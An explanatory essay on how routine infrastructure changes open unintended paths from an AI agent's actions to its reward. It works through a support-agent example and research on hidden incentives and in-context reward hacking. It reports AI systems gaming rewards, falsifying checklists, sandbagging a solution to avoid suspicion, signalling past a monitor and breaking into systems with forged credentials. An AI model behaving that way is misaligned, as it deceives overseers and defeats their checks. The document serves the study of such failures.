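# How routine infrastructure changes can open new paths from an AI agent's actions to its own reward

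## The agent, its reward and the infrastructure between them

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as answering a customer, calling a software tool or running code. Its developers train it, or choose between versions of it, using a number called its reward, which represents how well it did. Several steps connect an action to its reward. A server passes on the agent's output, a customer or a test reacts, one program turns the reaction into a score, and another sends the score to wherever training or selection takes place. A path to reward is any chain of causes that starts at the agent's action and ends at its reward. The designers usually have only one path in mind, in which the agent scores well because it does the task well.

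Engineers can change this infrastructure without altering the model, the task or the reward formula, and still change how the agent's actions affect its reward. A new routing rule or a wider permission may let an action influence the score in a way it previously could not. If this new causal path does not depend on doing the task well, it is an unintended path. The change that opened it may still meet the usual standards of operations work by making the service faster, cheaper to run and more reliable.

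Reward hacking occurs when an agent gets a high reward in a way its designers did not intend. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) discussed it in an influential early paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, using a fictional office-cleaning robot as the example. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes, and one rewarded for each mess it cleans can make more messes. If an agent finds a flaw in the code that computes its reward, they wrote, the flaw is from its point of view "not a bug, but simply how the environment works".

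Some of the causes Amodei and colleagues list bear directly on infrastructure. The chance that a workable hack exists grows with the complexity of the agent and its options, much as the chance of a bug grows with the length of a program. Some physical device has to compute even a reward as abstract as a board game score, so an agent with enough reach could interfere with the device. They also describe an ad-placement system that shows popular ads in larger type. The larger type draws more clicks, which make the type larger still. The system counts the clicks correctly, but the count no longer measures which ads people find useful, because the way the system displays the ads affects how many clicks they get.

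### What the components do, and who changes them

A busy online service runs as many identical copies of one program, called replicas, mostly on different machines. Google's *Load Balancing in the Datacenter*, a chapter of the company's book on running large systems, puts the typical number at 100 to 1,000. A load balancer assigns each request to a replica. The simplest rule, round robin, takes the replicas in turn and skips any that is down or has signaled that it is shutting down. Requests need different amounts of processing and machines differ in speed, so the load can still be uneven. Google found that the busiest replica could use twice as much processor time as the least busy. Two identical requests can therefore go to replicas that differ in speed and load.

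An autoscaler sets the number of replicas. In Kubernetes, a widely used system for running services across many machines, it is a loop that runs every 15 seconds by default. Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling* gives the rule:

desired replicas = current replicas × (measured load ÷ target load), rounded up

If ten replicas are running at 90% of their processor allowance and the target is 60%, the loop increases them to fifteen. To keep the replica count from fluctuating, it ignores deviations of less than a tenth of the target and, when load falls, uses the highest count it calculated in the past five minutes.

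A cache stores earlier results so that they don't have to be fetched or computed again. When someone asks for a result the cache already holds, they get the stored copy and the program behind the cache doesn't run. Permissions are rules about which person or program may read, write or run what. A program usually proves its identity with a credential (a login or a key), and many programs often share one for convenience.

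Staff change these components through tickets. ServiceNow's *Change types*, the documentation for a product that manages such requests, lists three types. A normal change goes through assessment, peer review and sign-off by an advisory board to check that it is complete, accurate and minimally disruptive. These checks do not include what an agent's reward depends on. A standard change, such as renewing a security certificate, is routine enough to be approved in advance and goes ahead without a new review. An emergency change, which ends an outage or patches a vulnerability that attackers are exploiting, skips peer review and goes straight to the board. Boston University's *Engineering IT Change Management* allows incident responders to document an emergency change after making it.

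Other changes involve no ticket. The autoscaler's loop can change the number of replicas several times a minute with nobody watching, and according to Google's *Introduction* to the same book, load often shifts from place to place several times an hour. The chapter also attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes in a live system. That figure can't be applied to unintended paths to reward, but it is some evidence that surprises in running systems often come from changes. Outages are also easier to notice than unintended paths to reward, because users complain.

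### How a deployed system goes on being optimised

A path to reward affects an agent's behaviour only if some process pushes the agent to take it. Four such processes can act on a system already in use.

Online reinforcement learning is the most direct. Developers repeatedly update the deployed model using rewards computed from its real use, making high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The update depends only on the score, so it reinforces an answer that scored well because of some accident of the servers as much as one that earned the same score by being good. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor, a maker of coding software, turns its users' reactions into reward and can ship a new version of its model as often as every five hours.

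Other developers collect logs for days or weeks, keep the better examples and train the next version on them. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes such a loop at Airbnb. Forty support workers compared pairs of suggested replies while serving customers and recorded which ones they used, over more than 5,000 cases. A language model then filtered the examples, dropping about a third of those meant for the reply-writing model, and the retrained models went back into service. The time between updates fell from three months to weeks. The 2021 Interconnects essay *How all machine learning becomes reinforcement learning* argues that such loops share the core of reinforcement learning even where nobody calls them that. The model in service influences what users do, and their behavior becomes training data for its successor. The current model shapes more of that data when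 the wait between versions is longer.

In live testing, the operator sends some customers to version A and others to version B, and keeps whichever scores better. OpenAI reports that Intercom, a customer-service software company, compared resolution rates and customer satisfaction this way when it moved its support agent, Fin, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.1. Such testing changes no weights, but it favours whatever raises the score, including things that have nothing to do with the model. For example, Tabacof (2025) reports in *Slower Feels Smarter?* that Intercom's engineers added a delay of 5, 10, 15 or 20 seconds to a tenth of Fin's conversations and changed nothing else. The share of conversations that counted as resolved rose by up to 2 percentage points.

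Most of the rise came from what Intercom calls assumed resolutions, in which the customer receives an answer, gives no feedback and does not ask for a human. Customers who gave up waiting could be counted here, because the answer only has to be delivered, not read. Confirmed resolutions, in which the customer says that the answer helped, also seemed to rise, by 0.4 points at the longer delays. This puzzled the team, whose best guess is that a slower reply looks more thoughtful. A slower version could therefore win a test against a better one, and Tabacof concludes that such tests have to correct for delay.

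The remaining process needs no developer: an agent working on one long task can try something, see the result and repeat what worked, all with fixed weights. This is usually called in-context reinforcement learning, and the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists it among the ways reward hacking can arise after training. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* with the word game Wordle. They hid the solution in a file that the model could find, let the model play ten games in a row with full memory of the earlier ones, and ran 20 such series per model. Three models used the file, often only after several games, and once they had used it they almost always did so again. Two other models never used it. A word game with a planted file is very different from a production system, but three models still took up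 a shortcut partway through a series without any change to their weights.

A fixed model with none of these processes acting on it cannot learn from reward to use a shortcut to a higher score that a permission change opens. It may still take the shortcut because of habits from earlier training. In 2026, OpenAI models undergoing cybersecurity tests broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's investigation found evidence that training may have inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviour behind the incident. In one training run, agents had increasingly learned to probe and exploit parts of their environment. An agent with that habit might try a newly opened shortcut the first time it encounters one.

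### A support agent on ten replicas

Consider an online shop whose customers write to a support agent. The agent runs on ten replicas, each with a copy of the same model, and a load balancer gives each incoming message to one of them. An autoscaler adds replicas when they get busy and removes them when they are idle. A response cache keeps answers to common questions. When a conversation ends, a scoring service marks it 1 if the agent solved the customer's problem and 0 if it did not. The service has no way to check whether the parcel turned up or the refund arrived, so it goes by signs: the customer said that the answer helped, or left without complaining or asking for a human. Every night a training job takes the day's conversations and marks, updates the model and loads the new version onto all the replicas. The intended path is short:

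answer → customer's problem solved → score → update

Intercom has a real product similar to the invented shop's. VentureBeat reported in March 2026 that the company had trained Fin's new answering model, Apex, with reinforcement learning on real resolution outcomes. Intercom charges $0.99 per resolved conversation, so its income and the model's training depend on much the same count. Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* describes a flywheel in which data from customer conversations keeps producing new models. The advertised gain for the next version is 8.6% more confirmed resolutions, a stricter measure than the overall resolution rate because it excludes customers who leave without saying anything.

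Now suppose that the shop's operations staff, wanting to save money, raise the autoscaler's target from 60% to 85% processor use. Last week a long answer took a few seconds and customers stayed to read it. On the busier replicas it takes twenty, and some customers have gone by the time it appears. The scoring service marks those conversations as solved, and that night the training job makes long answers slightly more likely. The model that went into the week, the task and the scoring rule are all as they were, yet length now pays in a way that it did not before:

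long answer → delay → customer leaves → score → update

An agent has a reason to use such a connection only if its actions change the delay and the delay changes its score. Tabacof's experiment with a real agent, Fin, supports the second link. The first link is an inference, because engineers added the delay in that experiment and Fin's choices did not affect it.

The evidence for the wider claim is also uneven. There are documented AI cases involving reward pipelines, shared storage and credentials. Jackson and colleagues recount that Cursor's model learned to avoid bad marks through a gap in how the company collected its data. A message board emerged among agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart but that had access to a common package service. Axios reports that another OpenAI model found signing-key material left behind by earlier agents and used it to create a new administrator credential.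 In the Cursor and package-service cases, the opening was part of the set-up the company had chosen, so they are better evidence that agents use such paths than that routine changes create them. For load balancing and autoscaling, the argument rests on worked examples like the shop's and on ordinary cloud failures that involved no learning agent.

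## When a new connection gives the agent a reason to use it

When the shop's staff raised the autoscaler's target, they tied the length of an answer to its score. Whether a new connection like this gives an agent a reason to use it depends partly on which things affect which, and partly on the numerical values involved. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams to separate the two.

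A causal influence diagram is a set of nodes joined by arrows. One node stands for the agent's decision, one or more for its reward, and the rest for variables such as a customer's patience or the contents of a cache. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. An arrow into the decision means that the agent can observe that variable before it chooses. The arrows never form a loop, and none leaves a reward node. The diagram does not show how strong each effect is. Calculating an expected reward also requires a function for each variable and probabilities for the random influences, and many different sets of functions and probabilities fit the same diagram.

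### The path criterion

Take some variable X, such as the contents of the shop's cache. A decision may affect the reward through X and through other routes at once, so Everitt and colleagues isolate the part that goes through X. They start from an optimal policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions that earns the highest expected reward available. They then imagine X taking the value it would have had under some action d, while everything else still responds to the action the policy chose. Write U for the ordinary reward and U(X_d) for the reward in the imagined case. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X when, for every optimal policy, some d gives

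expected U(X_d) ≠ expected U

where both expectations are conditional on what the agent observes. X matters here only as a means to reward. If every good answer also lengthens a log file that nothing reads, the agent has no such incentive on the log file, however reliably its best policy makes the file grow.

Checking the definition takes the full model. The theorem built on it takes only the diagram, which makes it useful to someone who has to judge a change without trustworthy numbers. In a diagram with a single decision, an instrumental control incentive on X is possible exactly when a chain of forward-pointing arrows runs

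decision → … → X → … → reward

If no such chain exists, either the decision cannot reach X or X cannot reach the reward. In the first case, X has the same value whatever the agent does, so replacing it with its value under another action changes nothing. In the second, changing X does not affect the reward. In both cases the expected reward is the same with or without the replacement, so the agent has no incentive on X.

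Suppose a chain does exist. Everitt and colleagues need only one model that fits the diagram and contains the incentive, so they build a very simple one. The agent chooses 0 or 1, each variable along the chain copies the one before it, and every other variable is 0. The reward then equals the choice, so the only optimal policy chooses 1 and earns 1. If the agent still chose 1 but X took the value it would have had after a choice of 0, the variables after X would copy that 0 and the reward would be 0.

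If the path is missing, the incentive is therefore absent from every model that fits the diagram. An existing path means only that at least one such model has the incentive, and that model may be quite unlike the real system. For example, the shop's scoring service might read a cache entry but discard it because it has no order number. The diagram would still contain a path through the cache, but the agent would gain nothing from it.

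Everitt and colleagues apply the criterion to a system that recommends posts and earns reward from clicks. Posts affect the user's opinions, which affect clicks, so the system may have an incentive to change those opinions, for instance by stirring up emotions that make clicks easier to predict. Rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original tastes removes the arrow from opinions to reward. An infrastructure change can do the reverse by adding the one arrow missing from a path between an agent's actions and its reward.

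### A planted cache entry

Suppose the shop's support agent can write to the response cache, because the company wants it to save good answers for reuse. It can answer a customer honestly, for an average score of 0.70. It can also answer and plant a favourable entry in the cache, such as an invented note that earlier customers were delighted with this very reply. Composing the note takes some attention away from the customer's problem and costs 0.05, so planting earns 0.65. The scoring service has no access to the cache, and the diagram has two branches that never meet:

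decision → answer → score

decision → cache entry

Staff then let the scoring service read the cache so that it can look up how similar answers did instead of recomputing this. With probability 0.5, the service picks up the planted entry, which adds 0.20 to the score. The second branch now leads to the score.

| | Honest answer | Answer and planted entry | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 0.70 | 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65 | Honest |
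| After the change | 0.70 | 0.65 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.75 | Plant |

The numbers here are invented to illustrate the definition. After the change, the best policy plants and earns 0.75. If the cache instead held what an honest answer would have left there, with everything else as it is under planting, the score would be 0.65. Because the two scores differ, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on the cache entry. Before the change, no cache entry could have affected the score.

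The flip depends on the probability of 0.5. Planting raises the agent's expected score only if the expected bonus exceeds the score lost by planting, which here requires a probability above 0.25. At 0.20, planting would earn 0.69 and honesty would remain the best policy at 0.70. The agent would still have an instrumental control incentive, because a favourable entry that appeared in the cache without the agent planting it would raise its score to 0.74. The definition leaves out any score the agent loses through other paths when it influences X. So a reviewer who finds a path still needs to find out whether the variable on it affects the score and whether the gain exceeds the loss from changing it. The second answer can change without a new arrow in the diagram. If a later update makes the scoring service consult the cache more often, the probability could pass 0.25 and planting would become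 the best policy.

### Present, revealed and pursued

Even when planting is the best policy, the agent won't adopt it until some process finds it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, distinguish three conditions. An incentive is present if the behaviour would raise the learner's performance. It is revealed if the learner would show the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training. It is pursued if the learner behaves that way. They call a present incentive hidden when the learner acts as if it did not exist.

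In the shop, the incentive to plant is present as soon as the scoring service starts using the cache. If the bonus goes to the conversation in which the agent planted the entry, the nightly training job can detect it and the incentive is revealed. If the entry raises only the next day's scores, and the job credits each conversation only with its own score, planting appears only to lower the score by 0.05 and the incentive stays hidden. Even a revealed incentive may go unpursued if there is too little data. If each score is 0 or 1, it takes roughly 640 conversations with planting and 640 without before a gap of 0.05 is twice as large as its sampling error, and an agent that almost never plants will be slow to collect the conversations with planting.

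Krueger and colleagues use the term auto-induced distributional shift for cases where a learner's own behaviour changes the data it will meet later. A news recommender can become more accurate by predicting its users better, or by changing them into people who are easier to predict. Such a shift can be welcome, as when a good collision warning prevents the crash it predicts. The cache change differs because the staff cause it. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this a reward-mechanism shift, meaning that the same situation, action and outcome now produce rewards differently. After the staff change how rewards arise, the agent can cause an auto-induced shift by filling the cache with entries that shape its later scores.

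Krueger and colleagues built two very small environments, which they call unit tests, to find out when a learning process reveals a hidden incentive. In the first, a program predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. If it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying on the next round and becomes trivial to predict. A program that does this makes a larger error now to get a smaller one later, and fails the test.

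The second is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates therefore averages 0 per round, while one that always defects averages −0.5. The training algorithm counts only the current reward, so the agent should learn to defect. Cooperation would mean that the long-term incentive had influenced it. This counts as a failure because the designers wanted a short-sighted agent, since an agent that ignores the future has no reason to try to change it.

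Ordinary training almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and slightly changes settings such as the learning rate. With large populations and short intervals, the learners often failed, even though the loss and the rewards had not changed.

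Krueger and colleagues identified two causes of these failures. Selection after several rounds favors whatever did well over those rounds, including behavior whose benefits come too late for the inner training to count. Failures also appeared with selection after every single round, which the longer horizon can't explain. For these, they hypothesize that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated a moment ago and is still receiving the benefit, so cooperation is correlated with higher reward. In a control experiment that supports this, Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action, mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs without a population, although this needed a particular starting point. Setting an algorithm to ignore the future therefore doesn't guarantee that it will. Live tests in which an operator keeps the best-scoring version of an agent look like the same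 general kind of selection layer, but this is an inference, because the study didn't cover deployed systems.

The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. A learner that cooperates leaves the benefit to whichever learner comes next, so selection no longer favours cooperation. In the unit tests, this reduced failures to near the level of ordinary training, except with ten learners and selection at every step, where cooperation still sometimes reached 20%. Routing rules can swap contexts by accident, as discussed in the section on load balancing.

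Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing a user an article raised that user type's interest in the topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. The simulation therefore had these shifts built in, and the experiment tested whether population-based training made them worse. Over 20 runs, population-based training made accuracy rise faster, the mix of users and their interests change faster, and interests move further in total. The extra shift appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, so less accurate ones seemed unable to exploit the opportunity.

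Context swapping had no significant effect on the shift under population-based training, and without population-based training it mainly hindered learning. Krueger and colleagues think the method is poorly suited to this setting because the copies diverge, so the right recommendation in one may be wrong in another. The same could happen across a company's regions or customer groups.

These early results come from tiny learners, an agent with one adjustable parameter that played the dilemma and a recommender network with a single hidden layer. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) later tested hidden incentives in language models. It trained Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to maximize, at each step, only that step's reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the step looked for later ones. The paper also applied the criterion of Everitt and colleagues to each step. It proved that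 ordinary reinforcement learning leaves the agent with incentives over all later states and rewards, while its own method leaves only incentives over those of the current step.

In one experiment, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten text. In the made-up data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. This avoided the monitor's penalty and let the model score higher than is possible without knowing nationality. The model with short-sighted training got the same feedback but did not learn to do this.

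Farquhar and colleagues then changed how the first step was scored. A frozen copy of the model read the summary and made the loan decision, and the result of that decision became the summary's score. The hidden signalling returned. The training was as short-sighted as before, but the new scoring method again let the summary affect the reward through a decision. This is a laboratory counterpart of letting the shop's scoring service read one more thing. Short-sighted training also doesn't prevent a shortcut that fits inside one step, such as planting an entry that raises the reward in the same conversation.

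### Following a path with fixed weights

All these experiments update or replace the learner. A language model can also start using a new path while its weights stay fixed, as the Wordle games with the hidden solution file showed. *COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this in-context reward hacking and traces it to work from 2024, including papers by Pan and colleagues. Each result, such as a score, a test report or a user's complaint, becomes part of the text the model works from on its next attempt. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* adds that the feedback can come from a goal the user states or from another model acting as evaluator. To learn this way, the shop's agent would have to see its scores or something that tracks them. Giving it read access to its past scores could therefore reveal an incentive even if the company never retrains the model.

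*Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024) measured how much such feedback changes a model's behaviour. In the main task, a model could reach a high score only by editing a checklist so that it appeared to have done research it had not done. The small model GPT-4o mini never did this in 10,000 separate attempts. When the researchers showed it its score after each attempt and asked it to reflect on how to do better, it falsely edited the checklist in 2% of series. Among stronger models of the time, the rate rose from almost zero to as much as 97%. None of the models tested on the most serious task, rewriting the code that calculates the reward, did it through reflection alone. The rates are little guide to ordinary use, because these tasks offered no honest way to a high score, but they show that single attempts can miss behaviour that appears after a few rounds of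 feedback.

Chen and colleagues ran a subtler test on programming tasks. They swapped the expected outputs of two test cases, so that correct programs failed, and showed models one failing test per turn. All six models they tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, ended with fewer correct programs than they started with. Sonnet kept getting worse over the turns, whereas it kept improving when the tests were correct. Explicit cheating, such as hard-coding the expected answer, was rare in most models. More often, a model decided it had misread the problem and solved a different one. That may be an honest mistake, since programmers normally have good reason to trust the tests. For an infrastructure team, the result is much the same, because the faulty feedback led models away from the task within a few turns.

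What a model learns this way is lost when the conversation ends, unless something saves it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) lists instructions that persist between uses as one place where reward hacking can take hold, alongside weights and selection among outputs. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) reports an example from environments with flawed scoring. A program rewrote a model's instructions to raise its reward, and the new instructions described the exploits in plain language. Deleting those passages removed much of the unwanted behaviour and kept the legitimate gains. An exploit in a shared prompt or memory file is therefore easier to spot than one in the weights, if someone reads the file.

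In the cases so far, the model had to find a path by chance and be rewarded for using it. A model that tries to work out what its grader wants could use a path as soon as it learned the path existed. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI, tested for this tendency in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call a model reward-seeking to the degree that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished. They then gave both copies a programming task. Each copy had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish the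 task only by using it.

The models were saved versions from the training of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version's rate was already close to 87% before it had seen any documents, so most of the difference came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty. A second task, on falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern. The grader's influence on coding style also grew during training, clearly in some tests and uncertainly in others.

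o3 is an old model by now, and OpenAI did not release these versions. Højmark and colleagues also collect evidence from newer ones. Anthropic reported that a Claude Mythos model obtained the correct answers without authorisation and then handed in a deliberately worsened solution, because a perfect one would look suspicious. METR, which evaluates AI models independently, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had built exploits into its intermediate submissions to expose a task's hidden tests. In about 5% of sampled training episodes of Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of awareness of a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's text had mentioned. Some recent models do, then, aim at the grader at least some of the time. How often a deployed support agent would go looking for a route through a cache is a separate question, and nobody in this literature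 has measured it.

Højmark and colleagues instilled the beliefs through further training, so we can't infer from their percentages what a model would do after merely reading a configuration file. Two transcripts they chose as illustrations suggest that reading can be enough to change a model's behavior. In one, a user asks for an odd number, but the model gives an even one because attached metadata shows that a grader rewards even numbers. In the other, a model finds the grading script in its workspace and adds irrelevant code because the script checks for it.

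### What the criterion leaves out

The criterion is applied to a diagram, so its results depend on the diagram being accurate. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that the causal links often follow from design choices, so the designers should know them. This is more true of a reward formula than of a shop's servers, where the person granting read access to a cache may not know that an agent writes to it. The criterion also doesn't rank incentives by strength, so on a richly connected system it can flag many paths when only a few matter. Everitt and colleagues also say that causal links that change over time are hard to express in such diagrams. Each routing or permission change requires a new diagram. To find paths that nobody thought to draw, engineers need experiments, such as adding noise to a variable and watching the score.

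The agent's beliefs about the system may also differ from the staff's. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) prove that the same path test applies to what an agent intends, but on the diagram the agent believes in. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would be just as good were that outcome guaranteed. In the cache example, if the favourable entry were certain to be there, an honest answer would earn 0.80 and planting the entry would earn 0.75, so an agent that planted it for the sake of the score would stop. An agent that doesn't know the scoring service reads the cache can't plant an entry with that intention, but the nightly update can still reinforce any habit that happens to leave favourable entries there.

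Real agents make many decisions, but Everitt and colleagues prove their result for only one. They point out that the choice of a whole policy can count as a single decision. The theorem then applies, but the analysis is less detailed because everything the agent touches at any time is downstream of one node. Farquhar and colleagues work step by step instead, which shows when an incentive arises. Loops also have to be split into time steps. An autoscaler's load determines the number of replicas, which in turn determines the load, and since the arrows in the diagram can't form a circle, each moment needs its own set of nodes.

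An open path also has no effect on training until the agent tries the action that would reveal it. GPT-4o mini's 10,000 failed attempts show that this can take a long time, but they offer little reassurance. Zero cases in 10,000 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a service with 50,000 conversations a day would produce about fifteen cases daily, all available to the next training run.

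Farquhar and colleagues found by accident a case where a model did not take up an action that would have earned it reward. In one run of the loan experiment, they reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, so that the model would have earned reward for openly mentioning nationality. It kept hiding the information in its tone. They suspect that the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training began, and so rarely tried doing so. A successor model with different habits might have found the reward quickly on the same infrastructure, with no infrastructure change for anyone to review.

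## The pipeline that turns outputs into reward

In an account published by Cursor, Jackson and colleagues describe the reward pipeline for Composer, the model behind the company's coding agent. The editor on the user's computer records how people react to the model's work. Backend programs collect these records, leave some examples out, and convert the rest into rewards. The training job then adjusts all of the model's weights, and the new version must pass a set of tests before it replaces the old one. Each cycle takes about five hours and uses billions of tokens (word fragments). An edit to any step before the weight update can change which examples reach training or what reward each one receives, and so how much a behaviour is rewarded.

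Concern about this kind of pipeline predates language-model agents. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) drew on experience at Google to describe two kinds of feedback loop. In a direct feedback loop, a model influences its own future training data, as live models often do. In a hidden feedback loop, two systems influence each other through the world. For example, one system might choose the products on a web page while another chooses the reviews. Improving the first changes what people click, which changes the second system's data, even though neither system reads the other's output.

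They also describe undeclared consumers, which are programs that use a model's output without the model's owners knowing. For example, a model writes its predictions to a log that anyone in the company can read, and an engineer with a deadline uses them because they are the most convenient signal available. In the shop, the scoring service becomes an undeclared consumer of the agent's cache entries if nobody tells the agent's team about the new read access. Sculley and colleagues worried mostly about maintenance costs and broken predictions, and they ran no experiments. If the agent is trained on reward, training can also reinforce any behavior that uses the hidden connection.

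### Recording and logging

Cursor's autocomplete model, Tab, makes it easy to see what a logging change does. Tab suggests code while a programmer types, and it should stay silent when the programmer would probably reject the suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025), illustrate the reward with 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion is worth

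0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so showing it pays exactly when p is above 25%. The real reward is more complicated, but the principle worked. The retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

Suppose someone saves storage by keeping every acceptance but only a random half of the rejections. A rejection then subtracts 0.125 from the reward on average, and the threshold falls to one in seven, or about 14%. The model would learn to show suggestions that users reject as often as six times out of seven. If a new version of the editor stopped recording rejections altogether, every suggestion with any chance of acceptance would have a positive expected reward. Keeping a random tenth of everything would make the training data noisier but leave the threshold at 25%, because the average reward for an acceptance and the average penalty for a rejection would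 shrink by the same factor. Sampling changes the incentives only when the sampling rate depends on the outcome or on something else the agent can influence.

A timeout can have a similar effect. Composer gets most of its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, and Cursor expects longer waits as agents take on longer tasks. Somebody has to choose when to stop waiting. Suppose a fix earns 1 if nobody complains and −1 if somebody does. Careful fixes draw complaints 20% of the time, always within ten minutes. Hurried fixes draw complaints 30% of the time, and half of those arrive after ten minutes but within the hour. With a one-hour window, careful fixes average 0.6 and hurried ones 0.4. With a ten-minute window, careful fixes still average 0.6, but hurried ones average 0.7 because half of their complaints arrive too late to count.

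### What a discarded example is worth

Composer often has to call tools, for instance to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, a step that looks like ordinary data cleaning. Composer learned to emit a broken call deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then never received a negative reward.

A simplified model shows why this paid. Let success earn 1 and failure −1, and count a discarded example as 0. If the chance of success is p, trying is worth

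p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

which is negative whenever p is below one half. On all of those tasks a broken call is the better choice.

| Chance of success | Trying | Broken call, discarded | Broken call, scored −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.6 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | −1 |

Cursor fixed this by including the broken calls as negative examples. In the simplified model, scoring them at −1 gives trying a higher expected reward whenever the chance of success is above zero. A penalty of −0.5 would have only partly fixed the problem, because breaking the call would still have a higher expected reward on tasks with less than a 25% chance of success. Those are the tasks where users most need the model to try or to admit that it can't.

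The training score is a poor guide to this problem. For example, a model might face 1,000 tasks, half with a 90% chance of success and half with a 20% chance, and score 1 for each success and −1 for each failure. If it tries them all, it completes about 550 and averages 0.1. If it breaks its calls on the hard half, it completes only about 450, but its average rises to 0.8 because the filter removes the broken examples.

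Counting a discarded example as 0 is exact only if the job trains on raw rewards. Many training methods first subtract the average reward, so a discarded example, which has no effect on the weights, is equivalent to an average one. If the average reward were 0.6, the agent would do better to make a broken call on any task where its chance of success was below 80%. Jackson and colleagues don't publish the formula for Composer's live training, so Cursor's real threshold may not be one half.

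Length limits raise the same issue. Some attempts in simulated training run past the maximum length, and other researchers had proposed leaving them out of the update. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, cites one group that got clearer and more accurate answers on short and medium reasoning tasks this way, and another that found outputs grew too long too quickly. The second result is unsurprising, because an overlong attempt receives no penalty if it is left out. Cursor saw no benefit from leaving these attempts out in small trials and kept them in. The report also mentions that Cursor sometimes checks tool calls more strictly in training than in production, to encourage precision. Under the old filter, a stricter check would have caused more calls to be discarded instead of scored.

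### Turning events into a score

Composer's other exploit did not depend on a filter. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a clarifying question, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Cursor wants Composer to ask questions when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward function meant that the incentive to ask never reversed, however often the model asked. Without a fix, the share of responses containing edits would have dropped steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the behaviour.

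If a question earns 0 and an edit earns 2p − 1, the arithmetic is the same as for the broken calls. The same fix wouldn't work, because a flat −1 for every question would teach the model to edit when it ought to ask. Jackson and colleagues don't say what they changed. One option would be to credit the question with the result of the edit that follows, so that asking increases the reward only when the answer improves the edit enough to justify the delay.

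Developers also add reward signals during training. Cursor's researchers watched Composer 2 for odd habits and introduced new rewards when they found them, such as leaving long chains of reasoning in code comments or using only the terminal. Each addition changes the balance among the existing signals.

In April 2025, OpenAI made a change of this kind to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. The ratings are often informative, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users can also favour agreeable answers. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. In OpenAI's early assessment, each change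 had looked beneficial individually, but together they may have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

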